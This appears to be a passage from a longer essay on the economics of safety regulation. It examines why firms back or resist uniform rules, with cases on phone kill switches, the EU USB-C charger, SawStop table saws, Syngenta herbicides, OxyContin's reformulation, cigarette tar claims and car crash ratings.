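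Congress addressed the wider problem in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic maker sue a brand company that won't sell it samples on reasonable terms. FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains that a court can order the sale, make the brand company pay the generic maker's legal costs and impose a further penalty. If the drug has a strict safety programme, the generic maker must first get the FDA's authorisation. The Act also made it easier for a generic to use a separate but comparable safety programme, which reduced what a brand company could gain by dragging out talks over a shared one.

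Generic makers have used the CREATES Act. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorisations and denied only two. This suggests that generic makers could usually handle the samples safely, although those with poor plans may not have applied. The generic maker Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics over a drug for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and dropped the case once Amicus agreed to supply the drug, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva’s Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*.

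Cox (2024), in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, argues that the Act is one-sided and its penalties are disproportionate enough to violate the Constitution. The penalties can reach the brand company's entire revenue from the drug during the delay. But smaller ones might not deter delays, because a company can earn far more from a few extra months without competition than it would pay in legal costs. The Act also protects brand companies from claims over a generic maker's careless handling of samples during testing, so they have little reason to cite liability when they refuse to sell.

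## Consumer electronics: phone locks, chargers and a patented saw

The argument's second premise is that a uniform rule makes rivals alike. That may not hold if one firm controls the means of complying, as Sandoz did with its blood tests. Whether rivals end up alike therefore depends largely on what the rule standardises. Phone makers have faced rules on an anti-theft lock, which each could build in its own way, and on a charging plug that all had to share. Table saw makers fought a rule on a safety device that one company had patented.

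### Who wanted a lock on stolen phones

Phone theft was a safety problem as well as an expense, because many thieves took phones by force. *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones* (Collins, 2013) cited a federal estimate that almost one in three American robberies involved a phone. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, pressed the industry to add a "kill switch", which lets an owner remotely disable a stolen phone.

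Apple led with Activation Lock, which it introduced in iOS 7 in September 2013. The feature stops anyone from reactivating an iPhone without the owner's Apple ID and password, even after erasing the phone. Apple controlled the iPhone's software, so it could do this without the mobile carriers' help. Two months later, the prosecutors' coalition, the Secure Our Smartphones Initiative (2013), addressed a letter to the heads of Google, Motorola, Microsoft and Samsung, but not to Apple.

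Samsung needed the carriers, which sold most American phones and decided which apps came with them. According to Computerworld, Samsung asked the five largest carriers in 2013 to let it preload LoJack, a locking and tracking service from the Canadian company Absolute Software. LoJack usually cost $30 a year, but Samsung offered the lock for free and would have charged only customers who wanted help recovering their phones. Absolute's chief executive at the time said the carriers were not interested. According to an email reported by Collins, Samsung had already put the software on some phones ready for shipment, and carriers had ordered it removed.

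Gascón accused the carriers of protecting "billions of dollars" in theft insurance premiums. This is plausible, but their financial interest was less clear than he suggested. Phone insurance also covered loss and damage, which a lock doesn't prevent, and fewer thefts would have meant fewer claims to pay. The carriers stood to lose mainly if customers stopped buying insurance because they no longer worried about theft.

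CTIA, the carriers' trade association, said hackers could use a kill switch to disable phones, including those used by the police and the Department of Defense. That was a reasonable concern about a badly designed lock. Verizon's explanation is harder to trust because it changed. The company first said no manufacturer had offered it a free kill switch for Android phones. It later acknowledged evaluating one with Samsung, and then said the app "did not pass the evaluation process".

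Samsung's conduct is more informative than its cautious public statements. The company was behind Apple and wanted to catch up, so a law that overrode the carriers could have helped it. The strongest resistance came from companies that didn't make phones.

### From a voluntary promise to a law

In April 2014, with Minnesota's legislature about to pass a kill-switch law, CTIA (2014) announced a voluntary commitment. Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft, the five carriers and the phone insurer Asurion signed it. They promised that new smartphones made after July 2015 would offer a free tool to erase the phone, lock it and prevent anyone else from reactivating it. Makers could preload the tool or offer it as a download. The carriers promised not to block it.

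Minnesota's law, which the governor signed in May, required little more than this. California's bill went further by requiring the lock to be on unless the owner turned it off. CTIA still opposed that bill after making its own promise, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *Lawmakers reject bill requiring cell phone kill-switch*. The Christian Science Monitor's *California passes smart phone 'kill switch' law* describes a CTIA letter in which Verizon, Google, AT&T and other signatories called the bill unnecessary. The industry also feared having to meet different rules in different states. It preferred a federal bill that would punish people for stealing phones or altering them illegally, much as carmakers had preferred laws that made drivers wear seat belts.

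The default setting mattered because a thief usually can't tell whether a particular phone has its lock on. Suppose an unlocked phone is worth $300 to a thief and a locked one is worth $50 for parts. If 20% of owners use the lock, the average stolen phone is worth $250. If 90% use it, the average falls to $75, so owners who leave the lock on also protect other people.

Thieves can easily tell an iPhone from a Samsung phone, however. If Apple's customers were the only ones with a good lock, thieves might turn to other brands, which would make the lock a better selling point for Apple. Schneiderman published a graph in June 2014 that seemed to show this happening. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, warned against reading too much into it, since a large percentage increase in Samsung thefts could still leave them well below the number of iPhone thefts.

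Apple at first opposed the California bill, which failed in the state senate in April. The bill's author said that amendments then removed the opposition of Apple and Microsoft (Thompson, 2014, *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances*). The amended bill applied to phones made and sold after July 2015, six months later than first planned, and no longer covered tablets. These changes gave Apple more time and less work, which suggests its main concern was the cost of compliance. If Apple had been determined to protect its lead, it would have had good reason to keep fighting the bill, which still required every rival to offer a lock.

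The governor signed the bill in August 2014 (Kopytoff, 2014). The law also barred cities and counties from imposing their own requirements and let only public prosecutors sue for penalties (California State Legislature, 2014). Apple turned Activation Lock on by default in iOS 8 the following month, well before the law took effect. Since each company could use its own lock, Apple could still compete on how well its version worked.

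### Whether the locks reduced theft

Phone robberies in San Francisco fell by half, from 2,368 in 2013 to 1,191 in 2016, according to police data reported by SFist (2017). Their share of all robberies fell from 56% to 37%. By these figures, other robberies rose by about 9%, so a general fall in crime can't explain the change. But the city had taken other measures against phone theft. KQED reported an 88% fall in phone thefts on the city's public transport, which officials attributed to police patrols and an awareness campaign.

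London offers better evidence about the lock itself. The Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) compared thefts of iPhones and Samsung phones before and after the release of iOS 7 in September 2013. By early January 2014, thieves were taking 3 to 15 fewer iPhones a day than the earlier trend predicted. Londoners reported almost 100,000 stolen phones in 2013, and iPhones made up just over half of the thefts in the data, so this was probably a reduction of about 2% to 11%. The Metropolitan Police's campaign against phone theft began in February 2013, too early to explain a sudden change after September. Police intelligence also suggested that stolen iPhones had lost value on the black market, as would be expected if the lock worked.

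The effect in other American cities was less consistent. The Wall Street Journal compared monthly iPhone thefts before and after Apple introduced the lock and found that they fell by 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin but rose by 32% in Seattle, according to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. DeGrasse, in *Does the kill switch work?*, suggested that thieves could still sell locked phones for parts and that they knew many owners hadn't turned the lock on. The figures also don't account for the growing number of iPhones in use.

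A Consumer Reports survey found that a third fewer Americans had phones stolen in 2014 than in 2013, although the Benton Institute's *Smartphone thefts are way down. Here’s why* noted that Consumer Reports had changed its method. Locks probably reduced theft, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Phone theft later became a serious problem in London again. Since 2023, the Metropolitan Police have been asking Apple and Google to block stolen phones from their cloud services, which would make the phones less useful abroad. Paul reported that British members of Parliament accused the companies of profiting from theft, since victims buy new phones. The carriers had faced much the same accusation in 2013. Google replied that it had invested in advanced theft protection, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. In March 2026, a government minister still described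 such technical measures as options, according to the Home Office's *Mobile Phones* (2026).

### Europe's common charger

The European Union's charger rule had much more to do with waste and convenience than with safety. It is still relevant here because it is a uniform design rule that threatened something that helped one firm keep its customers.

In 2009, under pressure from the European Commission, Apple, Nokia, Samsung and other companies agreed to make phones that worked with a common micro-USB charger. A company could keep its own socket if it offered an adapter. Apple did this, while most other makers changed their phones. By the Commission's count, the number of charger types fell from about 30 to three.

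Apple introduced its Lightning connector in 2012. It was small and, unlike micro-USB, could be plugged in either way up. Companies needed a licence from Apple to sell certified Lightning accessories. The connector also created a switching cost, which is what a customer loses by changing brands. If a customer's Lightning cables and speakers would cost €80 to replace, Apple could charge up to €80 more than an equally attractive rival before the customer would gain by switching.

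Apple argued in 2020 and 2021 that a compulsory connector would stifle innovation. It also warned that making existing Lightning accessories obsolete would create waste. The innovation argument had some merit, because if the EU had made the 2009 agreement a strict law, every phone might have had to use micro-USB, a worse plug than Lightning. The waste argument was weaker, because the switch would create that waste only once, while different plugs would have kept creating waste for as long as they existed.

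The EU adopted Directive 2022/2380 in November 2022. According to the European Parliament, products including phones, tablets, cameras and headphones needed a USB-C socket from 28 December 2024. Laptops followed on 28 April 2026, although Heise's *Notebooks will be required to charge via USB-C* notes exceptions for high-performance machines. The directive also covers fast charging, so any compatible charger works at the same speed. The law applies only to devices that charge by wire, as ComReg's *Common Charger Directive (CCD)* explains, so a phone that charges only wirelessly wouldn't need the socket. The Commission can update the technical requirements, but a company that invents a better plug can't replace USB-C with it in Europe on its own.

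The benefits for each person are small. The European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024) predicts consumers will save about €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers, or roughly 55 cents per EU resident. Discarded and unused chargers amount to about 11,000 tonnes of waste a year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's 'common charging' rules now in force* (2025).

Apple's marketing chief said in October 2022 that the company would have to comply with the EU's USB-C rule. Apple put USB-C on the iPhone 15 worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline. It promoted the change as a convenience, since one cable could now charge an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac. It also differentiated its own phones by giving the more expensive Pro models a socket that transferred data much faster.

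The cost of compliance does not explain Apple's resistance well, because Apple already made laptops and tablets with USB-C. Licence income, the switching cost and a dislike of outside control are all more plausible reasons. Makers of Android phones had less reason to object, since most of their newer models already used USB-C. As the second premise predicts, the firm that the rule would make more like the others objected most strongly.

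But the connector was probably not worth much to Apple by 2023. Moving apps, messages and photos to another phone was harder than replacing a cable. The common plug also made it easier for Android owners to switch to an iPhone. If Lightning had still been a major reason for customers to stay with Apple, the company could have kept it outside Europe or waited until the deadline.

### SawStop and the toolmakers

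The National Consumers League, an American consumer group, estimates that table saw blades injure 54,850 people a year, including 4,000 amputations. It estimates that these injuries cost society more than $4 billion a year, or about $73,000 per injury, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a blade brake for table saws in 1999 and founded SawStop with colleagues. Its saws put a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when a hand touches the blade. A spring then pushes an aluminium block into the teeth, which stops the blade within about 5 milliseconds and makes it drop below the table. The user usually gets only a small cut, but has to replace the brake and often the blade.

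SawStop tried to license the brake to the large toolmakers in the early 2000s, for a royalty of up to 8% of a saw's wholesale price. None adopted it. They said it was expensive and unproven and might stop the saw by mistake, for example when cutting wet wood. Gass believed they feared lawsuits, because selling some saws with the brake would make the others look defective. The legal risk proved real in 2010, when a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw after his lawyers argued that it should have had similar technology.

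SawStop began making its own saws. It also sued the toolmakers, alleging that they had agreed among themselves to reject the brake, but the case ended without a finding that they had.

In April 2003 Gass and colleagues asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the American regulator of household products, to require such protection on all table saws. The commission began work on a rule in 2011 and proposed one in 2017. Its revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), would have allowed the blade to cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that stood in for a finger and approached at 1 metre per second.

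Toolmakers preferred a voluntary standard that required a better guard over the blade. The Consumer Product Safety Commission provisionally concluded that the standard did not adequately address blade injuries. Users have to remove guards for some cuts and may not put them back.

The proposed rule was written as a performance standard, but if SawStop's patents covered every practical way to meet it, it would work more like a uniform design rule, with one company owning the design. Bosch's experience showed that this was a serious possibility. In 2015 Bosch launched a saw that pulled the blade below the table without damaging it, and SawStop accused Bosch of patent infringement. In 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of the saw.

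Suppose a rival of SawStop sells a saw to shops for $400 and makes a profit of $40. If the rule forced it to license SawStop's patents for an 8% royalty, it would owe SawStop $32 per saw. Unless it could raise its price, it would lose four-fifths of its profit, even before paying for the brake. If SawStop refused to license the patents, the rival might have to stop selling table saws. So it would have reason to oppose the rule even if its customers wanted safer saws and the parts cost nothing.

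SawStop was in the opposite position to the safety leader in pricing models of minimum standards, because a patent holder can charge rivals for catching up or stop them from doing so. If SawStop had made all its patents free, the rule would have threatened its main selling point.

In 2017 the German company Tooltechnic Systems bought SawStop's patents. At a hearing in February 2024, its American business offered to open one important patent to everyone once a rule took effect. The offer answered part of the objection, but the company held many other patents that could still have led to lawsuits. The offer also depended on the government first creating a market for the technology, whereas Volvo had opened its patent on the three-point seat belt without waiting for a law.

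There were other objections, including price. The cheapest SawStop model cost about $900 in 2023, while a basic saw from another maker could cost less than $200. Some buyers would have kept an old saw or used a more dangerous method instead. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, said in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the commission still hadn't properly estimated the effect on them. According to a Consumer Product Safety Commission record of the vote, one commissioner argued in 2023 that the proposal left too many basic questions unanswered. The commissioner had written to SawStop and to Felder, an Austrian maker with a different system for protecting the user, to ask about their patents.

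The Consumer Product Safety Commission announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule, as the Federal Trade Commission had recommended. The safety commission's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* criticised rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition without reasonably improving safety. In its formal notice in September, the commission said that any future attempt at a rule would need a new proposal (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2025). Toolmakers could therefore still sell saws without the brake in 2026.

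The concern about competition was justified in 2003, when SawStop's patents were new, but it was less convincing by 2025, because patents last about 20 years and the earliest ones had begun to expire. The commission could also have delayed the rule's start until the important patents expired or their owner agreed to license them on fixed terms. If the consumer group's estimate was right for the whole period, about 56,000 people suffered amputations between 2011, when work on the rule began, and its withdrawal. A rule would have prevented only some of these, since people keep table saws for many years.

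### How the three disputes compare

| | Phone locks | Common charger | Table saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | Apple, with Activation Lock | Apple had a distinctive plug, but rivals later had USB-C | SawStop, which held the patents |
| What the rule equalised | The basic lock and, in California, its default setting | The socket and basic fast charging | The required protection, but not the right to use the technology |
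| Who objected | Mainly carriers and CTIA; Apple until California amended its bill | Mainly Apple | The large toolmakers, while SawStop asked for the rule |
| What settled it | A voluntary promise, then state laws with time to comply | An EU law, after a voluntary agreement that allowed adapters | The commission withdrew the proposal, so saws without the brake stayed legal |

The second premise fits the charger best, because every company had to use the same plug and could do so without Apple's permission. It fits phone locks only partly, since companies could still offer better or worse versions. It fails for table saws as long as patents limit who can comply. Predicting who will resist a safety rule therefore requires knowing who owns the technology needed to comply, as well as who sells the safest product.

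## When firms ask for the rule

SawStop asked the government to regulate the table saw industry, and other companies have sought rules for their own industries. Some wanted a rule because it would cost their rivals much more than it cost them, and others welcomed a uniform rule because it kept buyers from worrying about the product. In these cases the argument's third premise fails, because the firm's gains from the rule make up for any selling point it loses.

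### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the tactic in its title with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out. The predatory firm loses money at once and can only hope to earn it back. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market, because they produce less and the price goes up. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

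Suppose two firms make identical products and each chooses how many to produce. The price is 90 minus the total number of units, and production costs nothing until a safety rule adds a cost of *a* per unit for firm A and *b* per unit for firm B. Firm A then produces (90 + *b* − 2*a*)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number.

| Extra cost per unit | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
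| No rule | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 for both | 32 | 841 | 841 |
| 3 for A, 5 for B | 32.67 | 880 | 765 |
| 3 for A, 12 for B | 35 | 1,024 | 529 |

A's cost counts twice in the formula, so A gains only if the rule costs B more than twice what it costs A. The third row shows that a smaller advantage isn't enough. Salop and Scheffman's general condition is that the price a firm can charge for its existing output must rise by more than its average cost.

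Buyers pay more in every row with a rule. The example doesn't show whether they are worse off, because it leaves out how much safety they get for the money.

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Part of the reason is that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a mass of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). If a rule costs ten million buyers $3 each and earns three companies $10 million each, each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but few buyers would spend a day fighting the rule to save $3.

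Another ProMarket article argues that Stigler overclaimed. The airbag dispute supports this, since no carmaker wanted the passive-restraint rule in 1975. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, took a more moderate view. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the FDA's requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. The requirement may protect patients, but large companies can afford the trials much more easily than small ones. So a firm profiting from a rule is poor evidence that the rule is useless.

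### Climate rules and competitors' costs

Some of the best statistical evidence on raising rivals' costs comes from climate policy. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, studied which companies lobbied for a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it stalled in the Senate. The data covered 8,216 publicly traded firms in 276 industries, though the statistical tests used fewer because some financial information was missing. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill.

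Kennard used location to estimate what the bill would cost each firm's competitors. The bill would have made coal power more expensive, so Kennard measured the share of competitors in areas that relied heavily on it and the share in areas with coal reserves. Firms that were one standard deviation higher on either measure were more likely to lobby for the bill, by about 70% of the average rate. The emissions of a firm's own area made little difference. These are correlations, and location is only a rough guide to cost, but the pattern is what one would expect if firms cared about their competitors' costs.

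Individual companies fit the pattern too. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which got nearly 70% of its smelting power from hydroelectric contracts, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda depended on a supplier that burned coal, and it threatened to move to Mexico.

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity company, opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. After discovering that the requirement hurt its competitors' older gas plants far more than it hurt Xcel, the company joined the campaign for a stricter one in 2007. Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue in *How foes become allies* that such changes can happen over several rounds of policymaking, so a company's first reaction may be a poor guide to its later position.

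### Companies that turn against their own products

A company may want regulators to ban a product it invented. Metolachlor was the second most widely used herbicide in the United States when its maker, now part of Syngenta, developed a replacement called S-metolachlor. The new version worked as well with about 35% less active ingredient. After the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registered it in 1997, the company asked the agency to cancel its registrations for the old one. When generic makers applied to sell old metolachlor, Syngenta petitioned against them and then sued the EPA in March 2002.

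Syngenta (2002) had a real argument for the new version, which it said was letting farmers use about 20 million fewer pounds of the chemical each year. But the EPA had found in 1995 that most uses of old metolachlor posed no unreasonable risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina (*Syngenta Crop Protection, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2011). The agency registered the generic versions in 2002, and the court ruled in the EPA's favour in 2011.

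Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, found that Syngenta's behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Perlman tracked American limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015 and examined companies' petitions to change them. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after Perlman accounted for the pesticides' main safety characteristics. Companies asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. Farm groups, which have no newer pesticide to sell, were no more likely to seek stricter limits on old pesticides than on patented ones.

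Regulators depend on companies for information, so companies can use regulation to remove old products from the market. A manufacturer can reveal an old product's risks once it has a patented replacement. If the law requires new proof that old products are safe, the manufacturer can decline to supply it. Perlman found in congressional testimony that the companies with new products had lobbied for regulations that made old ones easier to remove.

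### OxyContin and the crush-resistant tablet

Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin is a harder case because the original version was plainly dangerous. Each tablet released the opioid oxycodone over about twelve hours, but people who crushed the tablets and snorted or injected the powder got the whole dose at once. In April 2010 the FDA approved a version that resisted crushing and turned into a gel in water. Purdue stopped shipping the original that August.

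The main patent on the original tablets expired on 16 April 2013, which should have opened a market worth about $2.5 billion a year to cheap copies. In March, Purdue asked the FDA to withdraw its approval of those tablets, according to RAPS's *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn*. On the day the patent expired, the FDA announced that it would not accept applications to copy them. FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) reasoned that the original and reformulated tablets relieved pain equally well but the original was easier to abuse, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Competitors could still develop a different abuse-resistant tablet but might have to use a more expensive approval process, so the decision raised their costs after Purdue had already paid for its own reformulation.

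In *Purdue Pharma & OxyContin*, the law scholars Sherkow and Rooksby disagreed about the decision. Sherkow called it "regulatory gamesmanship". Purdue had sold crushable tablets since 1995, and its patents on the new version would last until at least 2025. Rooksby, who had once defended Purdue in a patent case, replied that the company had filed patents on tamper-resistant tablets as early as 2001 and had spent $100 million on the research. Drug Store News reported that the attorneys general of 46 states, who had no stake in Purdue's profits, had also urged the FDA to require the same protection in generic versions.

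The timing is weak evidence of the FDA's motives. The agency had to settle the question before it could approve a generic, and the patent largely determined when that would be. The FDA also refused a similar request from Endo, which made the opioid Opana ER. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Decision* points out that Endo already had generic competitors, so a ban would have taken existing products off the market.

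The timing is more revealing about Purdue, which stopped selling the old tablets, waited more than two years, and asked for the withdrawal a month before the patent expired. Its safety argument could still have been correct, since a warning about a competitor's product can be both true and profitable. The same may apply when AI companies warn about open-weight models.

The evidence that the new tablet improved public health is mixed. The FDA said in 2013 that early studies "suggest, but do not confirm" a fall in snorting, injecting and other abuse that didn't involve swallowing. By 2020 the FDA had more data, and most members of an advisory panel agreed that the tablet had reduced snorting and injection, but they did not find that it had reduced opioid abuse or overdoses overall, The Hospitalist (2020) reported. A crush-resistant tablet doesn't stop people from swallowing too many, which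 remained the most common form of misuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020).

Some people who could no longer crush OxyContin probably switched to heroin. The review *Opioids and Chronic Pain* cites research showing that heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest before the tablet was changed. That pattern is hard to attribute to the new tablet alone, because at about the same time governments were closing clinics that prescribed opioids carelessly.

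The harm from people switching to heroin came from Purdue replacing the old tablets in 2010. In 2013, the FDA kept those tablets from returning as generics. Generics might have drawn some people back from heroin, but they could also have created new addictions. The benefit to Purdue was much more certain than the benefit to the public. Slajda (2013), in *FDA's OxyContin Ruling May Spur New Battles Over Generics*, reported that experts thought the ruling amounted to a major patent extension.

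### Agreements not to compete on safety

Firms may also want uniformity because talk about safety frightens buyers. Suppose five airlines each sell 200 of the 1,000 tickets in a market. One advertises that it crashes less often than the others. Its share rises from 20% to 22%, but the reminder about crashes puts off 5% of all travellers, so it sells 209 tickets, nine more than before. If the other four respond with similar campaigns and the market shrinks by 15% in total, each airline returns to a 20% share but sells only 170 tickets, 30 fewer than if none of them had advertised safety.

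American cigarette companies had this problem in the 1950s. As research began to link smoking to lung cancer, Philip Morris advertised "the cigarette that takes the fear out of smoking". In 1957 *Reader's Digest* published tar measurements that favoured Kent, a filter cigarette made by Lorillard, and Kent's sales rose sharply. Other companies responded with their own filters and figures, and the average tar per cigarette fell by roughly a third in a few years. In 1960 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) persuaded the companies to stop making tar and nicotine claims in advertisements. It was concerned that their figures came from inconsistent tests and that nobody had proved that less tar meant less disease.

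The economist John Calfee argued in "The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past" (1986) that the FTC had helped the industry. A company that promised a less harmful cigarette also reminded smokers that cigarettes were harmful. Companies did this to take customers from each other, although no trade association would have paid to spread that message. Once companies stopped making these promises, smokers heard less about the danger and companies had less reason to reduce tar. Cigarette consumption per adult did fall by about 9% between 1952 and 1954, when frightening advertisements were common, although news about cancer research was probably the main cause.

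The usual reply is that the advertisements misled people. Kent's original filter contained asbestos. Smokers of low-tar cigarettes tended to inhale more deeply or smoke more to get the same nicotine, so machine measurements understated what reached their lungs. A 2001 National Cancer Institute review found no convincing evidence that decades of changes to cigarettes had reduced disease. Consumption per adult rose about 8% between 1957 and 1959, while companies were competing hardest over tar. The advertisements may have reassured worried smokers who would otherwise have quit.

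The reply is persuasive about tar, which turned out to be a poor measure of harm. Calfee's point about incentives still holds, because a company gains little from a safer product if it can't tell anyone about it. The FTC allowed tar figures again in 1966, provided they came from a standard test. Lorillard left the industry's own advertising code that year to publish them. As the maker of Kent, it had more to gain from comparisons than most competitors.

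Airlines seem to avoid the subject of safety by custom, without any known agreement. In the 1988 film *Rain Man*, a character refuses to fly with any airline except Qantas, which he says has never crashed. Several airlines cut the scene from their in-flight versions of the film, while Qantas kept it.

Passengers probably lose less from this silence than smokers did. Fatal crashes are so rare that a large airline's record over a few years is a poor guide to its future risk, and regulators hold every airline to demanding minimum standards. Airlines that don't advertise against each other's safety records can also share reports of near misses more freely. But without comparisons, passengers can't reward an airline that spends more on maintenance than the law requires. Silence harms buyers much more when an independent test could reliably measure the differences between products.

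### A sharper form of the claim

A firm's position on a uniform safety rule depends on where it stands relative to the rule and to its rivals. It will support the rule if the burden on rivals, or the protection of demand for the whole category, is worth more to it than the cost of complying and any selling point it loses. This version of the claim makes several predictions:

- A firm that already complies will support the rule if its rivals would have to spend far more, unless buyers pay it a premium for being ahead of them.
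- If a rule costs every firm about the same, they will oppose it together, unless it brings in new buyers or protects them in court.
- A firm will ask for a minimum close to what it already does and resist anything much higher.
- A company that owns the technology needed to comply will campaign for the rule, especially when its older product is about to face cheap copies.
- If the hazard scares people away from the whole category, large firms will want to end comparisons between brands. A small firm with a better safety record is more likely to break the silence, because most of the lost sales would be its competitors'.
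- A firm will change sides when its position relative to its rivals changes, even if the rule stays the same.

The claim would be hard to defend if firms in similar positions regularly took opposite sides, or if companies often campaigned for rules that hurt them more than their rivals.

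## How resistance was overcome in the older industries

The argument that firms resist a rule to protect a selling point has four premises: the attribute earns money, the rule makes rivals alike, nothing compensates the firm for the loss, and the firm can influence the rule. Supporters of a rule can remove the firm's motive by making any one of these false. The car industry has the longest record of such attempts.

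### Crash ratings

In 1979 NHTSA began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results. A car carries about 36% more energy at that speed than at the 30 miles per hour used in the legal test, so a car that passed the legal test could still do badly. Car Safety Dance's *Car safety circa 1979* (2017), a hobbyist's analysis of the first 52 cars, gives an average head-injury score of 1,288 for the driver and 1,332 for the passenger. A score under 1,000 meant serious injury was unlikely.

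Joan Claybrook, then head of NHTSA, had the results turned into a consumer guide, *The Car Book*. Its author, Jack Gillis, had less than a year to finish it before January 1981, when a new president might take office. Most of the cars in it failed, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*. The Reagan administration then stopped publishing the book, but Gillis kept it going privately. Consumer Federation of America (2015) says carmakers tried to discredit the programme before they began to compete on its results. Gillis later ran the federation, so its account is partly a participant's.

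From the 1994 model year, NHTSA replaced the technical scores with ratings of one to five stars, which buyers could understand at a glance. Consumer Federation of America (2019) attributes the carmakers' change in attitude to consumer demand and the market success of high-scoring cars. By then, nearly all car advertisements included a five-star rating.

Europe went through the same change much faster. Euro NCAP, a testing programme backed by governments and motoring organisations, published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. The Rover 100, based on a 1980 design, got one star out of four for protecting adults. Manufacturers complained that the criteria were so severe that no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so that July. Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within a year.

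Ratings weaken the second premise, because differences between firms remain. They also give firms that lag on safety a reason to improve apart from the law. Ward, in *#NCAP40*, credits improvements in car safety to the combination of mandatory standards and consumer information. That seems right, since a rating alone does little for someone who buys the cheapest car regardless of its score.

A rating loses this effect once almost every car gets the top score. ISHN's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* compares American star ratings to inflated school grades and says carmakers learned to reuse a successful template for each new model. Some researchers also object that carmakers tune their cars for one severe crash, although most serious injuries happen in milder ones. Both problems suggest that rating organizations have to keep changing their tests.

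A vehicle's design can also limit how much ratings improve safety. In 2001 NHTSA began rating how easily vehicles roll over, and manufacturers responded by setting the left and right wheels of many new sport utility vehicles (SUVs) further apart. But buyers still wanted tall vehicles with plenty of ground clearance, and the wider spacing could only partly reduce the risk of those vehicles rolling over. NHTSA therefore turned to a technology that helps drivers avoid the skid that usually comes before a rollover.

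### Stability control

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995 on an expensive coupé. Two years later, its new small car, the A-Class, tipped over when a Swedish magazine tested it in a sudden swerve. Mercedes-Benz suspended sales and made stability control standard on the A-Class, so a fairly cheap model had it before many luxury cars did.

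As more cars got the system, researchers could compare their crashes with those of similar cars without it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) gives these estimates of how much it reduces crashes that involve only one vehicle:

| | Cars | SUVs |
|---|---|---|
| All single-vehicle crashes | 34% | 59% |
| Single-vehicle rollovers | 71% | 84% |

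NHTSA expected electronic stability control to save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on American roads had it. Few safety devices have had such good evidence before a government required them.

In 2005 Congress gave NHTSA until April 2009 to issue a rule to reduce rollovers, and NHTSA issued it two years early, in April 2007. About 29% of 2006 models had stability control, and manufacturers planned to raise that to 71% by the 2011 model year. The rule required stability control on essentially all light vehicles by the 2012 model year.

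Carmakers resisted stability control less than they had resisted airbags. In February 2007, the head of their main trade association presented the system to senators as one that companies had introduced on their own (McCurdy, 2007, *Statement of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers*). Several carmakers later petitioned for technical changes to the rule. According to Courthouse News, most new vehicles with the system already met the main part of the standard, and mainly the controls and dashboard displays needed work.

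Wide adoption weakens the second premise, as it probably had for airbags by 1991. Mercedes-Benz had already had years to profit from its lead. The stability control mandate still affected the cheapest cars, but their makers had probably not been advertising the feature.

The rule was also undemanding. NHTSA required roughly what systems already in production could do. Claybrook (2007), by then president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, complained in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* that every system on the road did more than the rule required. She feared that carmakers would switch to worse systems. In particular, the rule had no test for understeer, when a car turns less than the driver intends.

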